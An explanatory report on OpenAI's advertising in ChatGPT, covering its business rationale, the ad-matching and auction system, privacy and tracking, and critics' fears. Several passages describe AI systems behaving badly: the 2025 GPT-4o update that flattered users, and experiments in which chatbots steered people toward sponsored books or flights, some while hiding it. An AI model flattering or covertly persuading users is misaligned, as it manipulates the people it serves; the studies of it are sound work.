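# Advertising in ChatGPT: OpenAI's promises, its ad system, its critics and its rivals

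## Why did OpenAI start selling ads in ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in 2022. More than a billion people use it every week, most of them without paying. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to some of these people in the United States, and by October the ads ran in 89 countries. Each ad appears below the chatbot's answer, labelled "sponsored", and OpenAI's system picks it to suit the conversation.

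ChatGPT shows ads on its free tier and on ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. Plus and Pro, which the trade site PPC Land listed in January at $20 and $200 a month, do not have ads. The Business, Enterprise and Education plans don't have them either, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Fidji Simo signed OpenAI's 16 January announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). At the time, she ran OpenAI Applications, the division responsible for the company's consumer and business products, and she knew the advertising business well. According to Digiday's *From hatred to hiring*, she had spent a decade at Meta, where she launched ads in Facebook's news feed and eventually led the Facebook app, and then four years running the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

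Simo was in charge for only the first two months or so of ads. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness* (Ray, 2026) reports that she went on medical leave in April and announced on 9 July that she would move to a part-time advisory role because of a chronic illness. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has run the products since April. He shares her old duties with the finance chief, Sarah Friar, and the strategy chief, Jason Kwon, and OpenAI does not plan to replace her, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* names Asad Awan as head of monetization. Dave Dugan, who came from Meta in March, heads global ads solutions, the team that deals with advertisers, according to *OpenAI appoints ad sales duo for ANZ push* (McCleery, 2026).

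### From "last resort" to launch

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to describe advertising as something to avoid. At Harvard in May 2024 he called it a "last resort" and said that ads combined with AI were "uniquely unsettling" to him. He said he liked that people paid for ChatGPT and so knew that no advertiser had influenced its answers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

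In June 2024, a month after the Harvard remarks, OpenAI hired Shivakumar Venkataraman, who had led Google's search ads business. The hire may not have been about ads, but it kept the option open. In December, Friar told the Financial Times that the company had "no active plans to pursue advertising" but said it would consider new sources of revenue. Digiday treats that interview as the turning point. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was then about $4 billion, and it expected to burn $5 billion in cash in a year.

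By April 2025, leaked internal documents forecast $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029. OpenAI named Simo to the applications job in May. In July Altman said on the company's own podcast that he was "not totally against" ads, and in August Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said they would have to be "thoughtful and tasteful". By September Simo was looking for someone to run all of OpenAI's monetization and was meeting former Facebook colleagues about the post. Digiday also counts a September job posting for an ad-platform engineer as a sign, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the engineer would build systems for buying ads to market OpenAI, not for selling them.

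On 2 December 2025 Altman issued an internal "code red" directive that paused all advertising development, according to PPC Land. The pause cannot have lasted long, because OpenAI announced its plans on 16 January and the first US ads went live less than four weeks later.

OpenAI's rising costs may explain Altman's change of mind about ads better than the reason he has given, which is that Instagram's ads "added value" to him. Instagram was already full of ads in May 2024, and OpenAI's costs changed much more after that than Instagram did.

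### ChatGPT Go, the paid plan with ads

Go began in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees (about $4.40) a month, a price Willison (2026) found in OpenAI's release notes. OpenAI had launched it in 171 countries by mid-January 2026, when it announced its plans for ads and extended Go to the United States and everywhere else ChatGPT is available. At the time, Go subscribers got ten times as many messages, file uploads and generated images as free users, plus a longer memory of past chats and a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once). The US price was still $8 in April, when The Next Web listed the plans. In August, Go and the free tier were still the only plans with ads, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

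OpenAI says it shows ads to paying Go subscribers as well as free users because keeping both tiers fast and reliable takes a lot of infrastructure, which ads help to fund. Go costs $8 a month, $12 less than Plus. That is probably less than OpenAI wants to earn from someone with ten times the free allowance, and the lower Indian price falls further short. This is an inference, because OpenAI's announcements do not break down what a Go subscriber costs to serve.

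Free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. Oddly, OpenAI mentioned no such option at launch for Go subscribers, who already pay $8 a month. The only way it mentioned for them to avoid ads was to upgrade to Plus, which costs $20 a month, or to Pro.

OpenAI also promised to always offer some way to avoid ads, "including a paid tier that's ad-free". But a single such tier would be enough to keep that promise, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that OpenAI left open the possibility of putting ads in other paid plans.

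### The losses and the argument from access

OpenAI spends far more than it earns. In the first half of 2025 it took in $4.3 billion and recorded an operating loss of $7.8 billion. At the time, it expected to burn $115 billion through 2029 before making a profit in 2030, largely because it projected spending $450 billion to rent servers, according to figures Digiday took from The Information. The Next Web puts OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 at $13 billion. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives $20 billion, which looks more like the annualized rate at the end of the year than the total earned during it.

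By December 2026, OpenAI's revenue and losses had both grown. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, flat for two months and some 20% below what the company had expected. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. OpenAI is not about to run out of money, since a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. But it is preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027, and investors will want to see where the money will come from.

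Only about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays for it. OpenAI said on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, while OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), from October, gives a total of 1.2 billion people a week. Users who don't pay still cost OpenAI money to serve, and before February they brought in no subscription or ad revenue.

OpenAI expects ads to become a large business. In January the Financial Times reported that the company expected "low billions" of dollars from ads in 2026, a figure Goldman (2026) repeats in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. By April OpenAI was projecting $2.5 billion for 2026, $11 billion for 2027 and $100 billion for 2030. The 2030 figure is more than a third of the $265 billion a year that Goldman gives for Google's entire advertising business.

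OpenAI also says that ads widen access to ChatGPT. People who can't afford a subscription can use the free tier, but OpenAI limits their use because each message takes computing power. It argues that advertising revenue from free users can pay for higher limits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reports that Friar made this case at Davos in January, saying that the company's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Altman made it more sharply in February, in response to commercials in which its rival Anthropic attacked ads in chatbots. He argued that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, and that OpenAI had to reach "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions".

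OpenAI's argument that ads support access has some merit. A billion people a week use ChatGPT at little or no charge, and the servers cost money to run. The opt-out makes the trade explicit, since free users who accept ads get more messages than those who refuse them. The argument is weaker because OpenAI promised "fewer usage limits" in its January announcement without giving a figure for how far ads would loosen them. The access explanation is compatible with the financial one. Both start from the fact that most users do not pay, and a company with OpenAI's losses would have good reason to sell ads whether or not it cared about access.

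### What the ads have earned so far

OpenAI initially charged about $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared and asked advertisers to commit at least $200,000. Within ten weeks the rate had dropped to as little as $25, and a leaked sales deck from the ad-technology company StackAdapt offered $15. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress*, from May, describes limited ad space and "under-delivery", meaning that campaigns ran fewer ads than planned. Scarcity normally pushes prices up, so the drop probably reflects how few buyers would pay $60 for ads whose effect they could not measure.

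OpenAI next moved to cost per click (CPC), where the advertiser pays only when somebody clicks. Screenshots of the system in April showed bids of $3 to $5. At $4 a click, an ad needs about six clicks per thousand appearances to earn OpenAI the same $25. On 5 May the company officially introduced CPC bidding and Ads Manager, a tool for buying ads without going through a salesperson or an agency (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). That week it also removed the minimum spend for US advertisers, which it had already lowered to $50,000.

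The ad business grew quickly after that. The pilot had several hundred advertisers in April and thousands by late June (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*). By 31 August there were tens of thousands, in over 40 countries, and the business had a run rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Rijo (2026) counted 63 countries on 24 September in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*. In October there were more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries.

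In May, Axios wrote that OpenAI had "banked" over $100 million from the US pilot after six weeks. But PPC Land and The Next Web both describe the same $100 million as an annualized run rate, which would mean OpenAI was taking in about $2 million a week.

Some buyers have been unhappy with the ads. In March, CNBC reported that OpenAI could not prove they were working. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn in late August, days before the $1 billion announcement, that they saw no performance from ChatGPT ads. OpenAI pointed to an online shop that earned back three times its ad spending over 28 days. One customer chosen by OpenAI and a batch of LinkedIn posts are both weak evidence. Rising revenue is better evidence that some advertisers find the ads worth buying, though part of the rise comes from new countries, and The Information's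 *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* points to further discounts.

The newest figure, from early December, is an annual run rate of $3 billion. Friar said the ad business reached that pace after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion is about 6% of OpenAI's total run rate, and it comes from the busiest shopping week of the year. Actual ad revenue for 2026 will be much lower. It would be roughly $0.9 billion if the run rate changed steadily between the published figures and then stayed at $3 billion until the end of the year. That is well short of the $2.5 billion OpenAI projected in April, but close to the leaked forecast from 2025.

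August's run rate of $1 billion, divided among more than 1 billion weekly users, is less than $1 per user per year, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. This average understates ad revenue per person who sees ads, because the billion includes many people who saw none: subscribers to Plus and the other ad-free plans, free users who had opted out, accounts that OpenAI takes to belong to under-18s, and everyone in countries the ads had not reached. Ads had reached Europe only days before the announcement, and self-service buying in India and the Middle East began the same day as the announcement. December's figures, helped by Cyber Monday, work out to a higher $2.50 per user.

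To reach its $100 billion target for 2030, OpenAI would need about $83 a year from each of today's 1.2 billion users. That is nearly the price of a year of Go in the United States, and more than the roughly $53 a year it cost in India at launch. In forecasts that Digiday published in May, the research firm eMarketer expects annual revenue per user to rise from $3.50 in 2026 to $60 in 2030. Even at $60 per user, OpenAI would need close to 1.7 billion users to reach its target.

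## How are ads chosen, and what keeps them apart from answers and private chats?

OpenAI set out five principles for its ads in its announcement of 16 January 2026:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising in support of its mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, and always keeps ads separate and clearly labelled.
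- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: Users can turn off personalization and clear their ad data at any time. OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

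OpenAI also set two limits on the test. It would not show ads to anyone who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, and it would not show them near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It presented the principles as lasting commitments but set these limits only for the test, and in February it said it would expand "as safeguards mature".

OpenAI still excludes minors from seeing ads. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, its help page for advertisers, the company identifies minors from the age on the account and from age prediction "where available". A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date could see ads if the prediction is missing or wrong.

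### From conversation to ad

OpenAI described its ad system on 21 October in an engineering post, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. The steps below follow EconoTimes' account, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

An advertiser first uploads a headline, a short description, an image and a link. It can also add "context hints", which describe in ordinary language the conversations where its product might be relevant. The hints guide the system, but they don't work like keywords in search advertising and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation.

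Suppose a free user then asks ChatGPT to help choose a tent for a wet week in Scotland. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the system looks for ads whose numbers are close to the conversation's. Comparing the conversation with every ad would be slow, so the system uses an approximate index, which finds close matches quickly but can miss some. The search might return ads for tents, rain jackets and campsites.

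Next, a language model trained by OpenAI for this task reads the chat and selects some candidate ads. Osmundson (2026) notes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the model interprets what the user wants over several messages. For example, it could take into account that the user said earlier that they already own a tent and need to repair it.

Filters then check whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to get a response. They also apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, remove duplicates, and hold back campaigns that have spent their budget or are spending it too fast. An auction, rather than the language model that nominated the ads, picks the winner and sets the price. A last check can drop the winning ad if it is inappropriate or arrives too late. If the ad passes, another model writes a neutral introduction for it, and ChatGPT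 shows the ad below the answer.

The matching often works, but it can go wrong. In logged ChatGPT traffic cited by i-SCOOP, someone planning a trip to Beijing got one ad for a tour of the Great Wall and another for Chinese food delivery. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports a much larger test by the marketing-software company SE Ranking, which ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July. About 14% of the ads were no closer to the prompt than an ad picked at random. Prompts about newspaper subscriptions, for example, got ads for a direct-mail company. Both involve post and subscriptions, so the matching system may well have scored them as similar.

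### How the auction works

OpenAI calls its method a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but has not published the formula. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the ad with the highest result wins. The winning advertiser pays just enough to match the runner-up's result, often less than it bid.

In an example with invented numbers, Shop A sells general sports gear and bids $5 a click, with a relevance of 0.4. Shop B sells tents and bids $3, with a relevance of 0.9.

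- A's score is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0.
- B's score is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so B wins.
- B needed a bid of only 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22, to match A's score, so it pays $2.22 a click.

Showing the more relevant ad also earns OpenAI more in this example, because OpenAI earns money from these ads only when someone clicks. If only the bids counted, A would win and pay B's bid of $3 per click, which is more per click than B pays when relevance also counts. But if clicks are proportional to relevance, B's ad gets nine clicks for every four that A's would get, so OpenAI earns about $20 from B where it would have earned $12 from A.

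A can still win if it bids $7, which raises its score to 2.8, even though B's ad is more than twice as relevant. A would then pay 2.7 ÷ 0.4 = $6.75 a click. In February, OpenAI told users that when several advertisers matched, it would first show the one "most relevant to your chat". An auction that also considers bids doesn't fit that description. None of the five principles rules out such an auction, but users who read only the February post would have the wrong idea of how ChatGPT picks ads.

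Advertisers can bid for views or clicks. They can also have the system look for people who are likely to buy, while still paying by the click. Some advertisers now bid through Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places ads across many websites, but OpenAI's system keeps control of the ads, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

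### What OpenAI knows and what advertisers get

OpenAI always uses the current conversation to choose ads. With ads personalization on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories and the ads a user has clicked or hidden. The settings include one switch for personalizing ads and another for using past chats and memory. With personalization off, someone who asks about mortgages can still get a mortgage ad.

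The European version appears to use less data. On 31 August, just after ads reached most of Europe, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ChatGPT picked ads from the current topic and not from past chats or memories. In the United States, OpenAI had said from the first day that past chats could influence which ads people saw.

The current conversation's topic seems to matter most in choosing ads. According to AI Beat (2026), the independent researcher Buchodi captured the traffic between ChatGPT and a user's device and found ads that matched the current conversation, with no apparent profiling across sessions. This is useful evidence about which ads arrive, but OpenAI chooses them on its own servers, where outsiders can't observe the process, so a small effect from past chats would be easy to miss.

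In a larger study, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups, and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 64% lower odds for a $50,000 difference. The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to settle the question. They could not explain the income effect, which could come from advertisers' targeting or from differences between the simulated conversations.

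Advertisers get totals for how often their ads appeared, how many clicks and sales followed, and what they spent. They don't see chats, memories or personal details, and they can't look up which questions triggered their ads. But they can still learn something from a click, because a tag in the link can show which ad a visitor came from. If an advertiser wrote that ad's context hints for people going through a divorce, it can guess that the visitor had been discussing divorce. The matching is loose, so the guess will sometimes be wrong, and OpenAI has promised guardrails against narrow targeting.

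OpenAI uses conversion tracking to learn what people do after they leave ChatGPT. When a user clicks an ad, OpenAI adds a reference code to the address of the advertiser's page. The advertiser installs OpenAI's tracking code, called a pixel, connects its own server to OpenAI's Conversions API, or does both (Bircan, *How to Measure ChatGPT Ads*). If the user later buys something, the shop reports the sale to OpenAI, and the code links it to the click. Linkrunner (2026) describes a user who taps an ad for an app, closes the page, and installs the app four hours later after searching for it in the App Store. The click code links that installation to ChatGPT.

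The pixel can also report sign-ups and new subscriptions, according to The Next Web. So the most revealing data flows from shops to OpenAI, which users may not expect if they have read only that OpenAI doesn't sell their data. AI Beat pointed out in April that only OpenAI could see the whole path from ad to sale, so advertisers had to trust its figures. By August, OpenAI had added connections to outside measurement companies, according to the marketing company Evertune.

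Apart from its ads, ChatGPT's website and app also contact outside trackers. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, tested nine chatbots in Spain in May. All nine, including ChatGPT, contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, according to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026). Six of the nine websites passed on chat titles, links, prompts or screenshots. Rejecting cookies left about 81% of the outside services active across the chatbots tested.

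IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* warned that some chatbots let anyone with a link open a conversation, so a tracker that received the link could read the chat. This was the most alarming finding, but it does not apply to ChatGPT. *LeakyLM*, ndurner's critique of the institute's May report, found that this was possible only for Grok and some versions of Perplexity. The researchers also had no evidence that trackers had read anyone's chats. ChatGPT did not yet show ads in Spain in May, so the trackers there probably served analytics or OpenAI's own marketing. None of this breaks the privacy principle, because OpenAI promised privacy from advertisers, not from every company whose code runs on its site.

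### What has changed since the launch

OpenAI has loosened the limit on health the most. In April it stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, calling the change a "more precise approach". Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the ad rules between March and August. OpenAI now bars ads near conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, but lets some health and finance companies advertise if they meet stricter criteria. For example, ChatGPT might show an ad to someone comparing blood-pressure monitors, but should not show one to someone describing their own symptoms.

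SE Ranking's test suggests that ads on health questions are common. They appeared on 28.7% of healthcare prompts, compared with 25.9% of all prompts. In Google's AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine, the healthcare figure was 2.6%. SE Ranking sells software for tracking these ads, so it has a reason to make them look important. Its prompts were also commercial questions, not accounts of an illness, so the test doesn't show that OpenAI breaks its current rule. But the launch limit covered "health", not "personal health", and showing ads on healthcare prompts breaks that wording. OpenAI can fairly reply that the limit applied only during its own test of ads.

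Advertisers can also ask OpenAI to reach custom audiences, which are groups of people such as their existing customers. These don't require OpenAI to reveal any chats, so they fit the privacy principle. But they stretch OpenAI's February description of how it matches ads, which mentioned the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads, but not lists supplied by advertisers. How well custom audiences fit OpenAI's promise to prevent narrow targeting depends on how small a group it accepts, and on what happens when an advertiser combines one with specific context hints.

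ChatGPT has also begun showing ads while it generates images. OpenAI's wording allows this as long as the ads are labeled, because the company said only that it would "start" with ads at the bottom of answers. The same applies to the display ads that OpenAI was testing in early October (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*) and to the multi-image ads it introduced on 26 October. Digiday describes a portrait format that could put three or four ads side by side. None of the principles limits how many ads people see or how much of the screen the ads fill.

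OpenAI has also taken a larger role in writing the ads. Since October it can change an advertiser's headline, translate the text, resize images and choose a different landing page, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). With these changes and the neutral introductions, some of the words in an ad may come from an OpenAI model. The ad's label and its position below ChatGPT's answer have to make clear that those words are not part of the answer.

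Sponsored Agents make that distinction harder to draw. These are labelled chatbots that businesses pay for and that users can talk to after clicking an ad. OpenAI hinted at the idea in January, when it said people would soon be able to ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy. In April, when OpenAI was developing conversational ads with the advertising company Smartly, The Next Web (2026) warned that such ads could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content.

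Sponsored Agents follow the wording of the answer independence principle, since they are labelled and separate from ChatGPT's own answers. But they fit its purpose less well, because users get sales talk in the same form as the advice they came for and may extend some of their trust in ChatGPT to it. It is also less clear how the privacy principle applies, since it covers "your conversations with ChatGPT" and a chat with a business's agent may not count as one.

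### Can ads still influence the answers?

OpenAI runs its ads on separate services, models and code from those that write ChatGPT's answers. If the system works as described, the answering model normally has no ad in its input. This is an important safeguard because ads can easily sway language models. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by physicians, in which a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. Neither experiment tested ChatGPT's ad system, but both support keeping ads away from the model that answers.

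Users can share an ad with ChatGPT and ask questions about it, using a feature called "Ask ChatGPT". ChatGPT can refer back to that conversation in later chats if the user has chat history turned on. This doesn't obviously break the principle, since the user chose to share the ad. But the drug experiment is a reason to check whether ChatGPT stays even-handed once an ad is part of the conversation.

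Separate systems also can't rule out influence through training. OpenAI could train ChatGPT to favour companies that advertise, even if no ad ever reached the model while it answers. There is no good evidence that OpenAI does this. Asad Awan, its head of monetization, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios. However, users have no way to check. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raised this objection within two weeks of the January announcement.

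Product decisions are even harder to check. OpenAI could make ChatGPT more likely to treat vague questions as shopping questions, because those attract ads. Its advertising business would then influence answers even if no advertiser did.

The outside evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Lurie and her colleagues found that ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. In SE Ranking's data, when an ad appeared, the answer cited the advertiser's website only 3.6% of the time and mentioned the brand 4.4% of the time. The citation rate for Google's AI Mode was 11.5%. If companies could buy their way into ChatGPT's answers, these rates should be higher. But without knowing how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had not advertised, we can't rule out a smaller effect.

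The marketing agency Seer Interactive found a more suspicious pattern when it tracked 206,412 ChatGPT responses about 43 brands. The answers began to change on 1 December 2025, 46 days before OpenAI announced ads. The timing is weak evidence of a link to ads, because OpenAI changes ChatGPT often and for many reasons. Altman also paused work on advertising that same week.

A better test would put the same questions to free accounts with ads and free accounts that had opted out, and compare how often the answers recommended the advertisers. It would still miss a bias from training if both groups used the same model. To detect that bias, researchers would need to compare how ChatGPT treated companies before and after they started advertising, alongside similar companies that never did. OpenAI has the advertising dates and the old answers, and could let outside auditors use them.

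## Will advertising make ChatGPT behave like social media?

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day ads first appeared in ChatGPT. She had been a researcher there for two years and had helped shape how the company built and priced its models. That week she explained why in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

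Hitzig argues that a company funded by ads earns more when people use its product more, so it sets targets for use and its staff tune the product to meet them. Over time, she says, the company gradually weakens any promises that get in the way. Hitzig doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves, and she expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles. She worried about later versions, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

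In the full text, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she points to Facebook's early promises that users would control their data and vote on policy changes. Facebook later abolished the votes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Advertising may not fully explain why the votes ended. They bound Facebook only if 30% of users took part, and fewer than 1% did in the last one, in December 2012.

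John Battelle, a journalist who wrote a history of Google, expects the same pattern. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) calls the first ads "harmless enough" but notes that Google and Facebook also started with small, plain ads. He thinks the eventual system will "make Instagram look tame". He also noticed that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new ad formats and ways of buying ads. OpenAI has since added both.

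The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights borrows the term "enshittification" from the writer Cory Doctorow, who uses it for the way a platform first treats its users well to attract them, then favours its business customers, and finally squeezes the users for money. The Center doubted that advertisers would settle for a labelled box below the answer when people come to ChatGPT for personal conversation. Businesses can now pay for chatbots called Sponsored Agents, which suggests the Center was right.

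### Why critics think a chatbot could be worse

People tell ChatGPT things they would not post on Facebook. Hitzig lists medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God, and says people shared them partly because they thought ChatGPT had no hidden agenda. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, or roughly 340 million a week out of about 18 billion.

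OpenAI's rule against ads near conversations about personal health restricts only where ads appear. For US users with personalization on, a conversation about debt could in principle still affect an ad shown next to a different conversation.

Unlike an Instagram ad, a chatbot can also respond to objections. If someone says a pair of shoes is too expensive, it can use what they have already told it to suggest why the shoes are worth the price. ChatGPT's standard ads don't do this, but Sponsored Agents can.

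### Does OpenAI already tune ChatGPT for use?

OpenAI promised in January not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but time spent is only one measure of use. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, from August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it also paid attention to whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly. Someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every morning is a daily user but adds little to total time spent.

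Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had declared a "Code Orange" that October because of competition, and that one of the goals was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The target doesn't break the January promise. A more useful chatbot would attract more daily users, but a more flattering one might too, and the number alone wouldn't show the reason for an increase.

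OpenAI already had this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter and agree with users so much that the company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the new signal weakened the one that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other evaluations and a trial with users looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that users in the trial were more likely to come back daily.

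ChatGPT had no ads at the time. Leaked forecasts from that month show that OpenAI already hoped to earn money from free users, but its account of the update does not depend on ads. Subscriptions also give OpenAI a reason to encourage daily use, since people who use ChatGPT every day are more likely to pay for it and less likely to cancel. Keeping ads out would therefore not have protected ChatGPT from this kind of tuning. Ads make such tuning more tempting because they let OpenAI earn money from the large majority of users who never subscribe.

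### Does more chatting earn more money?

Hitzig's argument depends on extra use bringing in more money than it costs. This is nearly always true on Facebook, where other users write the posts for free and showing one more costs almost nothing. OpenAI, however, has to pay for the computing behind every ChatGPT answer.

OpenAI has not said what a free message costs. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's computing bill for 2025 at more than $9 billion. Dividing $9 billion by a year of messages, at 18 billion a week, gives a rough upper estimate of about one cent per message. The real cost of a free message is probably much lower, because the bill also covers training new models and serving business customers.

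At $25 per thousand views, each view earns 2.5 cents. The audit by Lurie and her colleagues found about one ad for every 35 conversations, according to counts in *CHO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses the audit's data. Ad revenue would therefore average about 0.07 cents per conversation. Even if a message cost only a tenth of the upper estimate, a one-message conversation would have lost money on average.

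Shopping questions earn far more. About a quarter of SE Ranking's commercial prompts drew an ad, which at the same price works out to about 0.65 cents per prompt. On these numbers, OpenAI would gain more from getting a user to ask about tents than from keeping them talking about their day. So ChatGPT pushing shopping too much is a more immediate risk than ChatGPT becoming hard to put down.

Idle conversation could also become profitable if computing gets cheaper and OpenAI keeps adding ads. OpenAI already gives free users who opt out of ads a lower message limit, which suggests that it prefers people to use ChatGPT with ads.

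### What happens when the answer itself is sponsored?

Several experiments have tested chatbots that promote products inside their answers. OpenAI says it will not do this, and its standard ads appear below the answer, so the results mostly show what users could face if OpenAI broke its answer independence promise.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

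| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

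The accuracy figures count anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Moving from search to a neutral chatbot did not significantly change what people chose. Telling the chatbot to persuade them had a very large effect, which the labels did not significantly reduce. Participants who had been persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of people in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money.

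The chatbots' most effective tactic seems to have been making the alternatives sound worse. They added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and both predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. A user would find this hard to notice because each caveat might be reasonable on its own.

The neutral chatbot is the closest match to ChatGPT's standard ads, though it put sponsored books among its recommendations. A Sponsored Agent looks more like the labelled persuader, which got most people to choose a sponsored book despite the label. But someone who opens a Sponsored Agent knows which business is paying for it, and may be more wary. The study also covered a single session and books costing $10 or less, so the effect on someone choosing a mortgage or phone contract could be quite different.

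*Ads that Talk Back (2024)*, an earlier experiment with 179 participants, tested a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its answers. Participants struggled to spot the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they knew about the ads, they found them manipulative and less trustworthy. A company that measured only user satisfaction could therefore conclude that hidden ads had improved its chatbot.

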